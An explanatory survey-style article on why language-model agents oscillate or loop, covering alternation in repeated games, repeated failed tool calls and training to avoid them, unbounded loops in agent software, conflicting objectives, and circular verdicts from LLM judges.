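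The prompt also included the game's equilibrium, a 50/50 mixture of heads and tails. Strict alternation matches those proportions exactly, but it makes each move predictable, which mixing is meant to prevent.

### A habit of not repeating oneself

Models can alternate even without an opponent. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six recent models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. When both probabilities were one half, five of the six switched letters 80–99% of the time. These five included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so alternation isn't confined to small or outdated models. All 48 of Gemma 4 31B's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas random choice would do so only about a quarter of the time.

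The same bias appears when a model writes a whole sequence at once. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked models including Qwen 2.5 7B to simulate 20 coin flips. Even at higher temperatures, most models switched between heads and tails an average of about five times in every eight flips, compared with 3.5 for a fair coin. The bias persisted when the task was to produce other random sequences, such as assignments of patients to two treatments.

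These findings make a non-strategic explanation of the game results more plausible, but Lorè and colleagues never asked their agents to be random or to split their choices evenly. In Foster's experiment, the three commercial models nearly always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, even when they could see their earlier choices. Their alternation looks like an attempt to balance their record of choices. It is still unexplained why Qwen 2.5 7B would try to do this in Harmony, where only points count.

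### One sentence before each move

Half of the games allowed "cheap talk", the game theory term for non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. In these games, each agent sent one short sentence before every move, and neither saw the other's until both had written theirs. The prompt included an instruction not to reveal which action they would choose.

Across the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, average switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9%, reaching 11% for Qwen, 18% for Granite, 17% for Gemma and 29% for Falcon. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Lorè and colleagues found less switching in 71 combinations, more in five and no clear change in 20. Switching fell in all 48 combinations with Qwen or Granite, the two models that had been switching most, so they account for much of the average drop. The five increases all involved Gemma or Falcon playing as friends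 or colleagues.

Agents that exchanged messages also played A more often, and their average scores rose in all four games. Qwen's average in Harmony nearly doubled, from 2.37 to 4.68 points per round. Greater stability alone would not guarantee higher scores, because an agent can also settle on B.

Studies of other models have mostly measured cooperation, with mixed results. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that one-word messages raised cooperation from zero to 96.7% in a Stag Hunt with four different models. In another game, where agents paid into a shared fund and could punish one another, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that in repeated games, agents cooperated less when they exchanged ordinary-language messages or none at all than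 when they exchanged most kinds of numerical message.

### Uncertainty and shifting probabilities

A message could reduce switching by making an agent surer of its move in each round, or by keeping its preference the same from one round to the next. Suppose an agent plays A with probability p in one round and q in the next. If the two draws are independent, the chance that its moves differ is

p(1−q) + (1−p)q = (q−p)² + p(1−p) + q(1−q)

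The squared term measures how far the probability shifts between rounds, and the other two terms measure the agent's uncertainty within each round. If p and q are both 0.5, the chance of a switch is 0.5, all of it from uncertainty. For the agent mentioned earlier, whose probability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of a switch is 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the shift.

Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from games with messages, changing only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Reduced uncertainty accounted for 8.7 points and smaller shifts for 4.2. Irrelevant text, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered expected switching by 7.4 points, almost entirely by reducing uncertainty. When they presented the same text as a message from the partner, expected switching rose by 8.2 points.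 Any extra text may therefore make Qwen more decisive, but the content matters when the text seems to come from the partner.

Deleting the latest message made almost no difference for Granite, even though messages had reduced its switching by 73.5 points in actual play. Much of this gap is probably due to the replayed histories, which came from games where agents had already exchanged messages and mostly kept to one move. That record stayed in the prompt after the latest message was deleted.

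### Removing an internal direction

The researchers also changed the models' internal activity during play. They compared Qwen's activity after a message about mutual benefit with its activity after a message about maximising one's own score, and took the average difference as a direction. They then removed the component of Qwen's activity along that direction each time it chose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not when it wrote messages. Doing this at layer 22 of 28 raised switching from 6% to 70%. Falcon's largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20.

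As Qwen alternated, its average uncertainty at each move was low, about what a 97-to-3 preference would produce. In terms of the formula, the intervention mostly made Qwen's probabilities shift between rounds.

The experiment shows that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but not exactly what. Lorè and colleagues did not remove random directions during play for comparison. The two messages also favour different moves, so the direction may represent a preference for A or B as well as an attitude towards cooperation.

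### Larger models and longer games

All of these results come from four small models run without extended reasoning at a temperature of 0.8. The games were too short to show whether the alternation would have lasted. The instructions always listed A before B, and the researchers did not repeat the high-switching games with the labels or their order swapped.

The names of the moves can greatly affect how models play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that their three larger models, answering without reasoning, cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were called Circle and Square, the models played an inconsistent mixture of the two, even though the payoffs were the same.

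Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests also suggest that a larger Qwen model would do better in Harmony. They generated six games with neutral labels in which, as in Harmony, each player has one move that is always better, and no outcome suits both players more than the one where both choose that move. They then measured how far the overall frequencies of the players' moves were from the equilibrium. Perfect alternation would give a distance of 1, but Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 0.10 or less in every game. Llama 3 70B was further away, at 0.22 to 0.68, so size alone does not ensure good play.

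Agents that exchange messages can play fairly steadily beyond ten rounds. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs and exchanged messages, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. Switching between cooperation and defection requires a defection in one of two adjacent rounds, so the agents could have switched at most about 22% of the time.

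Average cooperation rates rule out frequent switching between cooperation and defection only when they are close to 0% or 100%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so it switched between at most about 5% of pairs of adjacent rounds.

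## Agents that repeat failed actions

Agents that use tools often repeat an action that has failed, which is the opposite of the problem in Harmony, where agents lost points by changing a move they should have kept. Tool-using agents work in an act-and-observe loop. The model reads the task and the transcript so far and chooses an action, such as searching a database or running a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the transcript. The model then chooses again, until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

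Repeating the same failed action five times in a row is closer to a fixed point than to a cycle, because nothing around the agent changes. The agent oscillates only if it switches to another action and then returns to the first. Researchers usually call both patterns loops, and they count them in different ways.

### Two ways to count loops

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and receives exactly the same observation. In the paper's example, a model has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The model finds the server at row 3, column 0 but doesn't mark it, so two later searches return the same server. The loop ends when the model marks it.

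*TIDE* (2026) tracks the environment instead, meaning everything outside the model that its actions can affect. A cycle is a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state without repeating any other state on the way. A single action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the number of actions in these repeats divided by the total number of actions.

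The trace below applies both definitions to an agent in a room with a locked door and an empty drawer.

| Step | Action | Observation | Looping action (*DeLoop*) | Counts in loop ratio (*TIDE*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open door | It is locked | No | No |
| 2 | Open door | It is locked | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Open drawer | It is empty | No | No |
| 4 | Close drawer | It is closed | No | No |
| 5 | Open drawer | It is empty | Yes | Yes |
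| 6 | Close drawer | It is closed | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Open door | It is locked | Yes | No |

Four of the seven steps are looping actions, while the loop ratio is 3/7, or 43%. The difference is step 7, which repeats an earlier action but not the cycle just before it. The two measures would also differ for a robot that moves forward one metre at a time and reports "done" after each move. Every move after the first would be a looping action, but the loop ratio would be zero because the robot's position changes.

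The pseudocode in *TIDE* is narrower than the paper's definition because it stores only the most recently closed cycle. At step 5 the drawer is open again, which closes a new cycle (open, closed, open) and overwrites the one needed for the comparison at step 6. The pseudocode would therefore count only step 2, and it would never count strict alternation between two states. If the researchers' software works the same way, their published ratios mostly measure single actions that had no effect.

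Strict alternation seems rare. Chen and colleagues looked for cases where an agent called a tool with one argument, then another, then the first again within three calls. This happened in about 3% of tasks for Qwen3-8B, compared with 29% for exact loops. The count excludes alternation between different tools, as in the drawer example.

### When trying again makes sense

A failed request to a website may succeed a second later, so one retry is often sensible. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and a temporary fault clears on half of all attempts. A permanent fault is certain to cause three failures in a row, while a temporary one does so with probability 1/8. After three failures, the chance that the fault is permanent is

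(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 8/9

The next attempt succeeds only if the fault is temporary and clears. The chance of this is 1/4 before the first attempt, 1/6 after one failure, 1/10 after two, and 1/9 × 1/2 = 1/18 after three. If a retry uses one call and a success saves ten, retrying breaks even on average after two failures and uses more calls than it saves after three.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If a server is down for an hour, three failures within three seconds provide little more information than one. Waiting longer between attempts makes each failure more informative.

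Polling is another legitimate kind of repetition. An agent waiting for a program to finish may check the program's status every minute and receive "still running" each time. Every check after the first still counts as a looping action under the *DeLoop* definition. A limit on total waiting time suits polling better than a limit on identical results.

Chen and colleagues don't count a repeated call as a loop if it returns something new. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) instead allows for retries by counting a repeated action in the same state only from its third execution. The steps it counted made up 48%, 88% and 77% of all steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks. They also occurred in successful tasks, so the paper's system treats repetition as a sign that the agent may need help rather than proof of failure.

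### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues mainly used CodeGym, a set of programming problems converted into tasks that require many tool calls. They compared agents that kept their full transcript with agents whose harness replaced older parts with a summary when the transcript grew too long. The table gives the share of runs with at least one looping action.

| Model | Full transcript | With summaries |
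|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The harness began summarising at 1,400 tokens for Gemini and 4,096 for the other models, so the second column doesn't give a fair comparison between model families. Many Gemini runs were also too short to need a summary. On tasks where summarising occurred, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

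Runs with a loop failed more often. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Loops waste steps, but hard tasks also produce longer runs with more chances to repeat an action, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the loops caused.

*TIDE* measured loop ratios in five environments: BlocksWorld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks; FrozenLake, where it crosses a grid while avoiding holes; AlfWorld, where it does household tasks described in text; WebShop, where it buys products from a simulated shop; and Sudoku.

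| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Phi-4 | 12.3% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
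| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that larger models in the same family loop less, but the larger Qwen model looped less in only three environments and slightly more in FrozenLake and AlfWorld. Training a model to reason at length didn't reliably help either. It nearly eliminated Phi-4's loops in FrozenLake, but its loop ratio in WebShop rose from 2.6% to 35.7%.

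Strong models can still loop, despite the near-zero ratios for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, repeated itself in a fifth of CodeGym runs even when it had its full transcript. A single repeated call is enough to count a run in that rate, but it barely changes a ratio based on all actions.

The way an agent plans also affects how often it repeats actions. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole sequence of calls in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

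### When nothing changes

A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged. An agent that kept no transcript and always chose its most probable action would then repeat that action forever, by the finite-state argument. A real agent's transcript grows by only one failed attempt, which may not be enough to change the model's choice. According to *TIDE*, models' probabilities were more concentrated on a single action during loops than at other times.

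Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found evidence for this explanation using a mechanical puzzle. A robot had to move one of four joints on a board, but whether each joint could move depended on the positions of the others. OpenAI's o1 chose which joint to try, for up to 20 steps. It learned the positions from colour images, images with depth information, or an accurate written list. It solved eight of ten trials in each condition, but took up to 11 steps with colour images and up to 15 with the accurate list.

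To test whether mistaken perception could help, the researchers simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and sometimes told the model the opposite of what its action had done. The model succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of reports were false, and fell as that share rose further. They defined a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when all reports were accurate, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of reports were false.

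A false report that a stuck joint has moved can lead the model to try something else, which could explain both changes. But a report that is wrong 40% of the time is almost as uninformative as a coin toss, so the model may have done better just by trying joints more randomly. A comparison with random choices would show how much reasoning contributed. The simulation had only 30 trials at each noise level, and both models are old. With the real robot, the model misread more outcomes when it had depth information than when it had ordinary images, but it generally solved the puzzle more slowly, so misreading doesn't fully explain those results either.

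Raising a model's temperature makes its choices more random but does not directly change what it observes. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's temperature to 0.7, the share of runs with a loop rose slightly, from 57.3% to 63.3%, although the success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%.

### When the agent loses track of what it has done

The model repeated its server search because it had not recorded its progress in the environment. An agent can also lose the record of its progress from its own transcript. Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its most recent call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

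Keeping a record of an agent's actions is not enough to prevent loops over a whole run. Of the runs with summaries, 25.2% repeated a call whose full text was still in the transcript, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. Loops still occurred in 52–63% of runs when the summaries listed every action or warned about earlier ones.

The record helps the model tell loops from sensible retries. The researchers compared points where Qwen3-8B had looped with points where an earlier repeat of the call had returned something new. With the record, the model chose the call again in 16.5% of samples at the looping points and 51.7% at the others. Without it, the rates were much closer, at 53.3% and 64.8%.

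### When repetition encourages more repetition

A record of a failed action can also make a model repeat that action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models at points where a call was about to fail. Before the failure, that exact call was not any model's most probable output. After seeing the call and its error message, the models repeated it token for token in 19% of cases.

This seems to contradict the finding that deleting the record causes repetition, but the starting points were different. Qwen3-8B already favoured the calls it repeated, choosing them in about 74% of samples before it had made them. A record can make a model less likely to choose an action it already favours, but it can also give the model an action to copy that it would not otherwise choose.

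In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how repetition sustains itself when a model reasons in text. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The model repeats digits in a numerical loop and sentences in a statement loop, which often follows phrases such as "But maybe I can try". A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of LoopBench problems, but on only 6.7% of problems from a mathematics competition. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of LoopBench with reasoning turned on.

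The explanation involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the models the researchers examined, most attention goes to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Once a passage has repeated a few times, copies of it fill the recent text and receive more attention, which makes another copy more likely. The model's uncertainty about the next token then falls almost to zero, and its internal activity becomes nearly the same in each repetition. Higher temperatures made loops less frequent but did not eliminate them.

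The reasoning often starts to repeat before the wording does. A monitor of the models' internal activity detected 64–76% of statement loops before the text repeated, usually more than 1,500 tokens in advance. However, it raised a false alarm in 24–34% of cases without a loop.

LoopBench measures reasoning text, not tool calls, so applying its explanation to agents is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a transcript full of identical calls and observations is also repetitive text. When Qwen3-8B was given the full transcript on CodeGym, 2.3% of its first five steps were looping actions, compared with 13.9% of steps 15 to 19. Self-reinforcement would produce such a rise, but so would the growing number of earlier calls to repeat and the larger share of hard tasks among later steps, since hard tasks last longer.

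### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues used a model's own loops to train it to avoid looping. For each looping action, they searched the rest of the run for the first different action that was not itself a loop. They trained the model to prefer this later action at the point where it had looped. In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server over searching again. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and even a failed run can supply training examples.

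The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse outputs. If x is the transcript before the loop, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the looping action, training minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely, relative to the looping one, than it was under the original model. The table shows the results on CodeGym with summaries.

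| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

After training, the two larger models recovered most of the success they had lost through summarising. The smaller ones mainly became faster. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on these tasks, the same share as before training, when it had taken 13 steps, so the extra steps had not raised its average success rate.

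The loss can fall even if the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the looping action's probability falls further. Training had roughly this effect. At points where the original Qwen3-8B had looped, immediate repeats fell from 15.6% to 6.0% of choices. The model had mostly learned to stop, since the share of choices that declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 24.0%, while the share that matched the recorded way out of the loop stayed near 20%.

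A low loop rate can also mean that an agent gives up early. When Qwen3-8B was trained with a higher learning rate, only 0.7% of its runs contained a loop, but it took just 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks. Adding training pairs from other environments gave a better balance, with loops in 10.1% of runs and 30.3% of tasks solved. In two harder environments, this version looped less than the original model but also solved slightly fewer tasks.

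### Unlimited loops in real software

Repetition gets expensive when nothing forces an agent to stop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 public agent projects for what they call infinite agentic loops, which are paths through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects.

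One project's planner asks a model for a plan. If the reply is unreadable, the planner discards the error and asks again until it gets an acceptable reply. When an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds an instruction to produce "a real output" and calls the model again. Neither loop limits the number of attempts, and the second also makes the transcript longer each time.

The researchers' tool, IAL-Scan, examines a program's code without running it. It first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits, because agent frameworks express the same behaviour in different ways. It then builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others and looks for paths that return to their starting point. It keeps those that repeat a costly operation or add to stored data and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A language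 model then filters out likely false alarms. This reduced 340 candidates to 74, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after errors | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow steps that lead back to earlier ones | 9 |
| Messages that restart processing | 7 |
| Other feedback between agents | 5 |

These are flaws in code, not recorded runaway sessions. Most of the loops would normally end when the model returned a usable answer, and the study doesn't estimate how often they don't end. The small share of affected projects doesn't show that the problem is rare, because the tool covers only eight Python frameworks and missed at least seven cases that other methods found.

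### Step limits and duplicate detectors

A limit works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer evaluator from restarting that agent indefinitely. Even when every level has a limit, the limits multiply. Ten outer rounds, each running an agent for up to 20 turns with up to three attempts per turn, allow 600 model calls.

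Token use also grows faster than the number of steps if the model rereads the whole transcript at each step. If each step adds 500 tokens, a 30-step run reads 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 232,500 tokens. A 60-step run reads 915,000, nearly four times as many. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend limiting transcript size as well as turns, retries and time.

These limits don't change what the agent does before it reaches them. Chen and colleagues capped every CodeGym run at 30 model turns, and Qwen3-8B still looped in most runs with summaries. Ending a run as soon as a detector flagged the agent as stuck reduced the average number of steps from 15.0 to 13.1, but success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, but stopping early also prevents the agent from recovering.

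A detector can warn an agent that it is repeating itself. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a system that detects identical consecutive actions and longer repeated patterns, then adds a message suggesting a different strategy. In the CodeGym experiments, a similar reminder left the loop rate almost unchanged, at 58.7%.

The harness can also block a duplicate call and return the earlier result with a warning. With this blocker, only 5.7% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained an executed loop, about the same as after training. But the model still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and took almost as many steps.

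Blocking every duplicate call would also break polling. An agent checking whether a program has finished would keep receiving the old reply, "still running", even after the program ended. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, instead runs repeated calls and flags the agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row. Under the assumptions of the retry calculation, four failures would make a permanent fault 94% likely. A slow program could still trigger the rule, so polling needs an exception or a longer wait between checks.

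## Whether oscillation shows that the objective is underspecified

An agent that keeps trying a locked door may have a perfectly clear goal. This is awkward for a tempting explanation of oscillation, which is that a loop goes back and forth because nobody has said clearly enough what it should produce. The explanation rests on two premises:

1. A complete objective ranks outputs. For any two different outputs it determines which is better, and these verdicts fit together in a single order.
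2. A loop that follows this ranking replaces an output only with a better one, so it can't return to an output it has left.

The conclusion is that a loop that keeps returning to earlier versions lacks a complete objective. The second premise is sound, for the same reason that a fixed score keeps self-edited prompts from returning to an old version. But the premises imply only that a loop can't return if its objective is complete and it follows the objective's ranking. A return therefore shows that at least one of these conditions fails, but not which.

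### Oscillation with a complete objective

Some loops oscillate even when their objective clearly ranks the options. In the game Harmony, the points made one move clearly better, but Qwen agents still abandoned it every other round.

A defender of the inference could reply that behaviour reveals the real objective, so a model that gives up right answers under pressure must have pleasing the user as part of its objective. But if behaviour defines the objective, every loop that returns to an earlier output has an inconsistent objective by definition, and calling the objective inconsistent no longer implies anything about the instructions. A designer who wants to know whether rewriting the instructions would help needs to define the objective more narrowly, as whatever the instructions and tests specify.

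A loop can also oscillate when its objective ranks every version but the judge measures that ranking badly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports how often a model called JEV changed its choice between two statements when their order was reversed. The winner changed in 36.6% of the pairs where JEV was least confident and 11.5% of those where it gave its choice a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.95, it changed in none of 12,103 pairs. When unsure, JEV also tended to favour the second statement. In a loop that always lists the new version second, a judge like this would tend to accept any rewrite about as good as the current text. Two versions could then keep replacing each other even if one was slightly better.

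Missing information has a similar effect. In the permission example from code repair, the test suite fully specifies the objective, since the requirement to pass both checks ranks version C above A and B. But the model never sees both failures at once, so the prompt gives it only part of that objective.

Simultaneous updating can cause oscillation even without any of these problems. Suppose one agent writes a web page's headline and another writes the article. Each chooses a formal or casual tone, and both try to maximise the same score.

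| Headline | Article | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Formal | 3 |
| Casual | Casual | 2 |
| Formal | Casual | 1 |
| Casual | Formal | 0 |

Both agents know how the four possible pages score, and no two pages tie. They start with a formal headline and a casual article, and each then picks the tone that scores best with the other's latest version. The headline agent switches to casual while the article agent switches to formal, so the score falls from 1 to 0. In the next round both switch back, and the score alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

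If the agents take turns, every change raises the shared score, so the page can't return to an earlier version. When the article agent moves first, the page reaches a score of 3 in one step. When the headline agent moves first, the page reaches a score of 2 and stays there, because neither agent can improve it alone.

### Ties and conflicts

Objectives can be faulty in different ways, which need different remedies. The mildest fault is a tie. If "fair pay" and "fair compensation" are equally good, a loop that alternates between them wastes computation but does no other harm. The alternation stops if the loop keeps the current version unless the new one is strictly better.

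Leaving two outputs unranked is riskier than declaring them equal. Suppose the instructions don't settle whether a short or a long cover letter is better, and the short one contains a typo. Correcting the typo improves the short letter but still doesn't settle how it compares with the long one. A loop that accepts any revision not known to be worse could move from the corrected short letter to the long one, and then to the short letter with the typo, undoing the fix. Ties don't allow this, because a letter that is better than one of two equal letters is also better than the other.

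Oscillation can also occur because requirements conflict. If an abstract must stay under 100 words and describe twelve experiments in full sentences, a model that keeps fixing its latest violation will lengthen the text, shorten it and lengthen it again. Adding detail to these instructions doesn't help. The designer has to drop a requirement or decide which one takes priority. One could also call this underspecification, since the instructions don't rank the possible failures, but the term would then cover two problems with nearly opposite solutions.

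### Three drafts that beat each other

An objective can also combine sensible criteria in a way that produces no consistent ranking. Suppose draft A of a report explains its main finding well but omits several others. Draft B covers all the findings at length. Draft C is a dense list of abbreviations that still covers more than A.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
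| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A loop that adopts any draft that beats the current one on two of the three criteria will replace A with C, which is shorter and more complete. It will then replace C with B, which is clearer and more complete, and B with A, which is clearer and shorter. The cycle has period three, and every step is an improvement by the loop's own rule. Defining clarity, completeness or brevity more precisely wouldn't stop it, because each criterion already ranks all three drafts.

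The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785 for three voters who each rank three options. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a benchmark that compares language models on accuracy, speed and output length. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

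They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects, but this doesn't mean that most comparisons are circular. If three criteria ranked three models at random, they would produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time (in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). The benchmark covers 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three, so a search would usually find at least one cycle even if cycles were rare.

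Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a single line and each criterion has one best point, with quality falling on either side. Suppose three drafts differ only in length. Brevity favours the short one, completeness the long one, and clarity the medium one. The medium draft beats each of the others on two criteria, so the loop stops there. A, B and C can cycle because they differ in style and coverage as well as length.

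Weighting the criteria removes the cycle. If a draft earns three points for coming first on a criterion, two for second and one for third, each of the three drafts totals six. Counting clarity double gives A nine points, B eight and C seven, so the loop stops at A.

Points based on rank, however, depend on which other drafts are in the comparison. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. Scoring each draft separately on a fixed scale is safer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that comparisons are always consistent if they come from a single number that the judge assigns to each text independently.

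### Circular preferences in model judges

Many loops instead ask a model which of two versions is better. Its verdicts on three versions can be circular, like those on the three drafts. A judge that chose at random would produce circular verdicts 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are circular.

Several studies have measured this rate. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used answers to general instructions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used summaries. Gupta and Kumar's figures below are for judgements of coherence.

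| Source | Judge | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
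| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |

The studies used different texts and treated close calls differently, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of circular verdicts is close to what coin tosses would give. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was lowest when the answers clearly differed in quality and highest when all three came from similarly strong models, which suggests that its circular verdicts mostly involve near-ties.

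Even when few triples are cyclic, many tasks can contain at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33–67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples. If the triples were independent, even a rate of 0.8% per triple would give about 36% of documents at least one cycle. For Llama, the measured share was 33%. Mistral's rate would predict 90% under the same assumption, but the measured share was 50%, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents.

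*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to any circular group, not the share of triples. *ELSPR* also counts a group as circular if A beats B while both tie with C, and it treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie. A judge that often gives ties or order-dependent verdicts will therefore score high even if it seldom produces a strict cycle.

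### Noise or a stable cycle?

A circular verdict may be an accident that would disappear on a second run. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistency within one run and agreement between runs are separate properties. A judge that made up a new random ranking for each run would never contradict itself within a run, but its runs would disagree. A judge could also repeat the same cycle in every run. In the paper's tests, models prioritised homeless households and emergency patients. Llama had the fewest circular verdicts within a run, while Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

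*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain inconsistent choices. Seven open models repeatedly compared every pair in sets of 50 items. Two tasks called for judgement (which joke was funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit), and two had factual answers (which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life).

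Suppose every item has a fixed score and the errors are independent and alike for all items. Then if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, for example, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule on all four tasks more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

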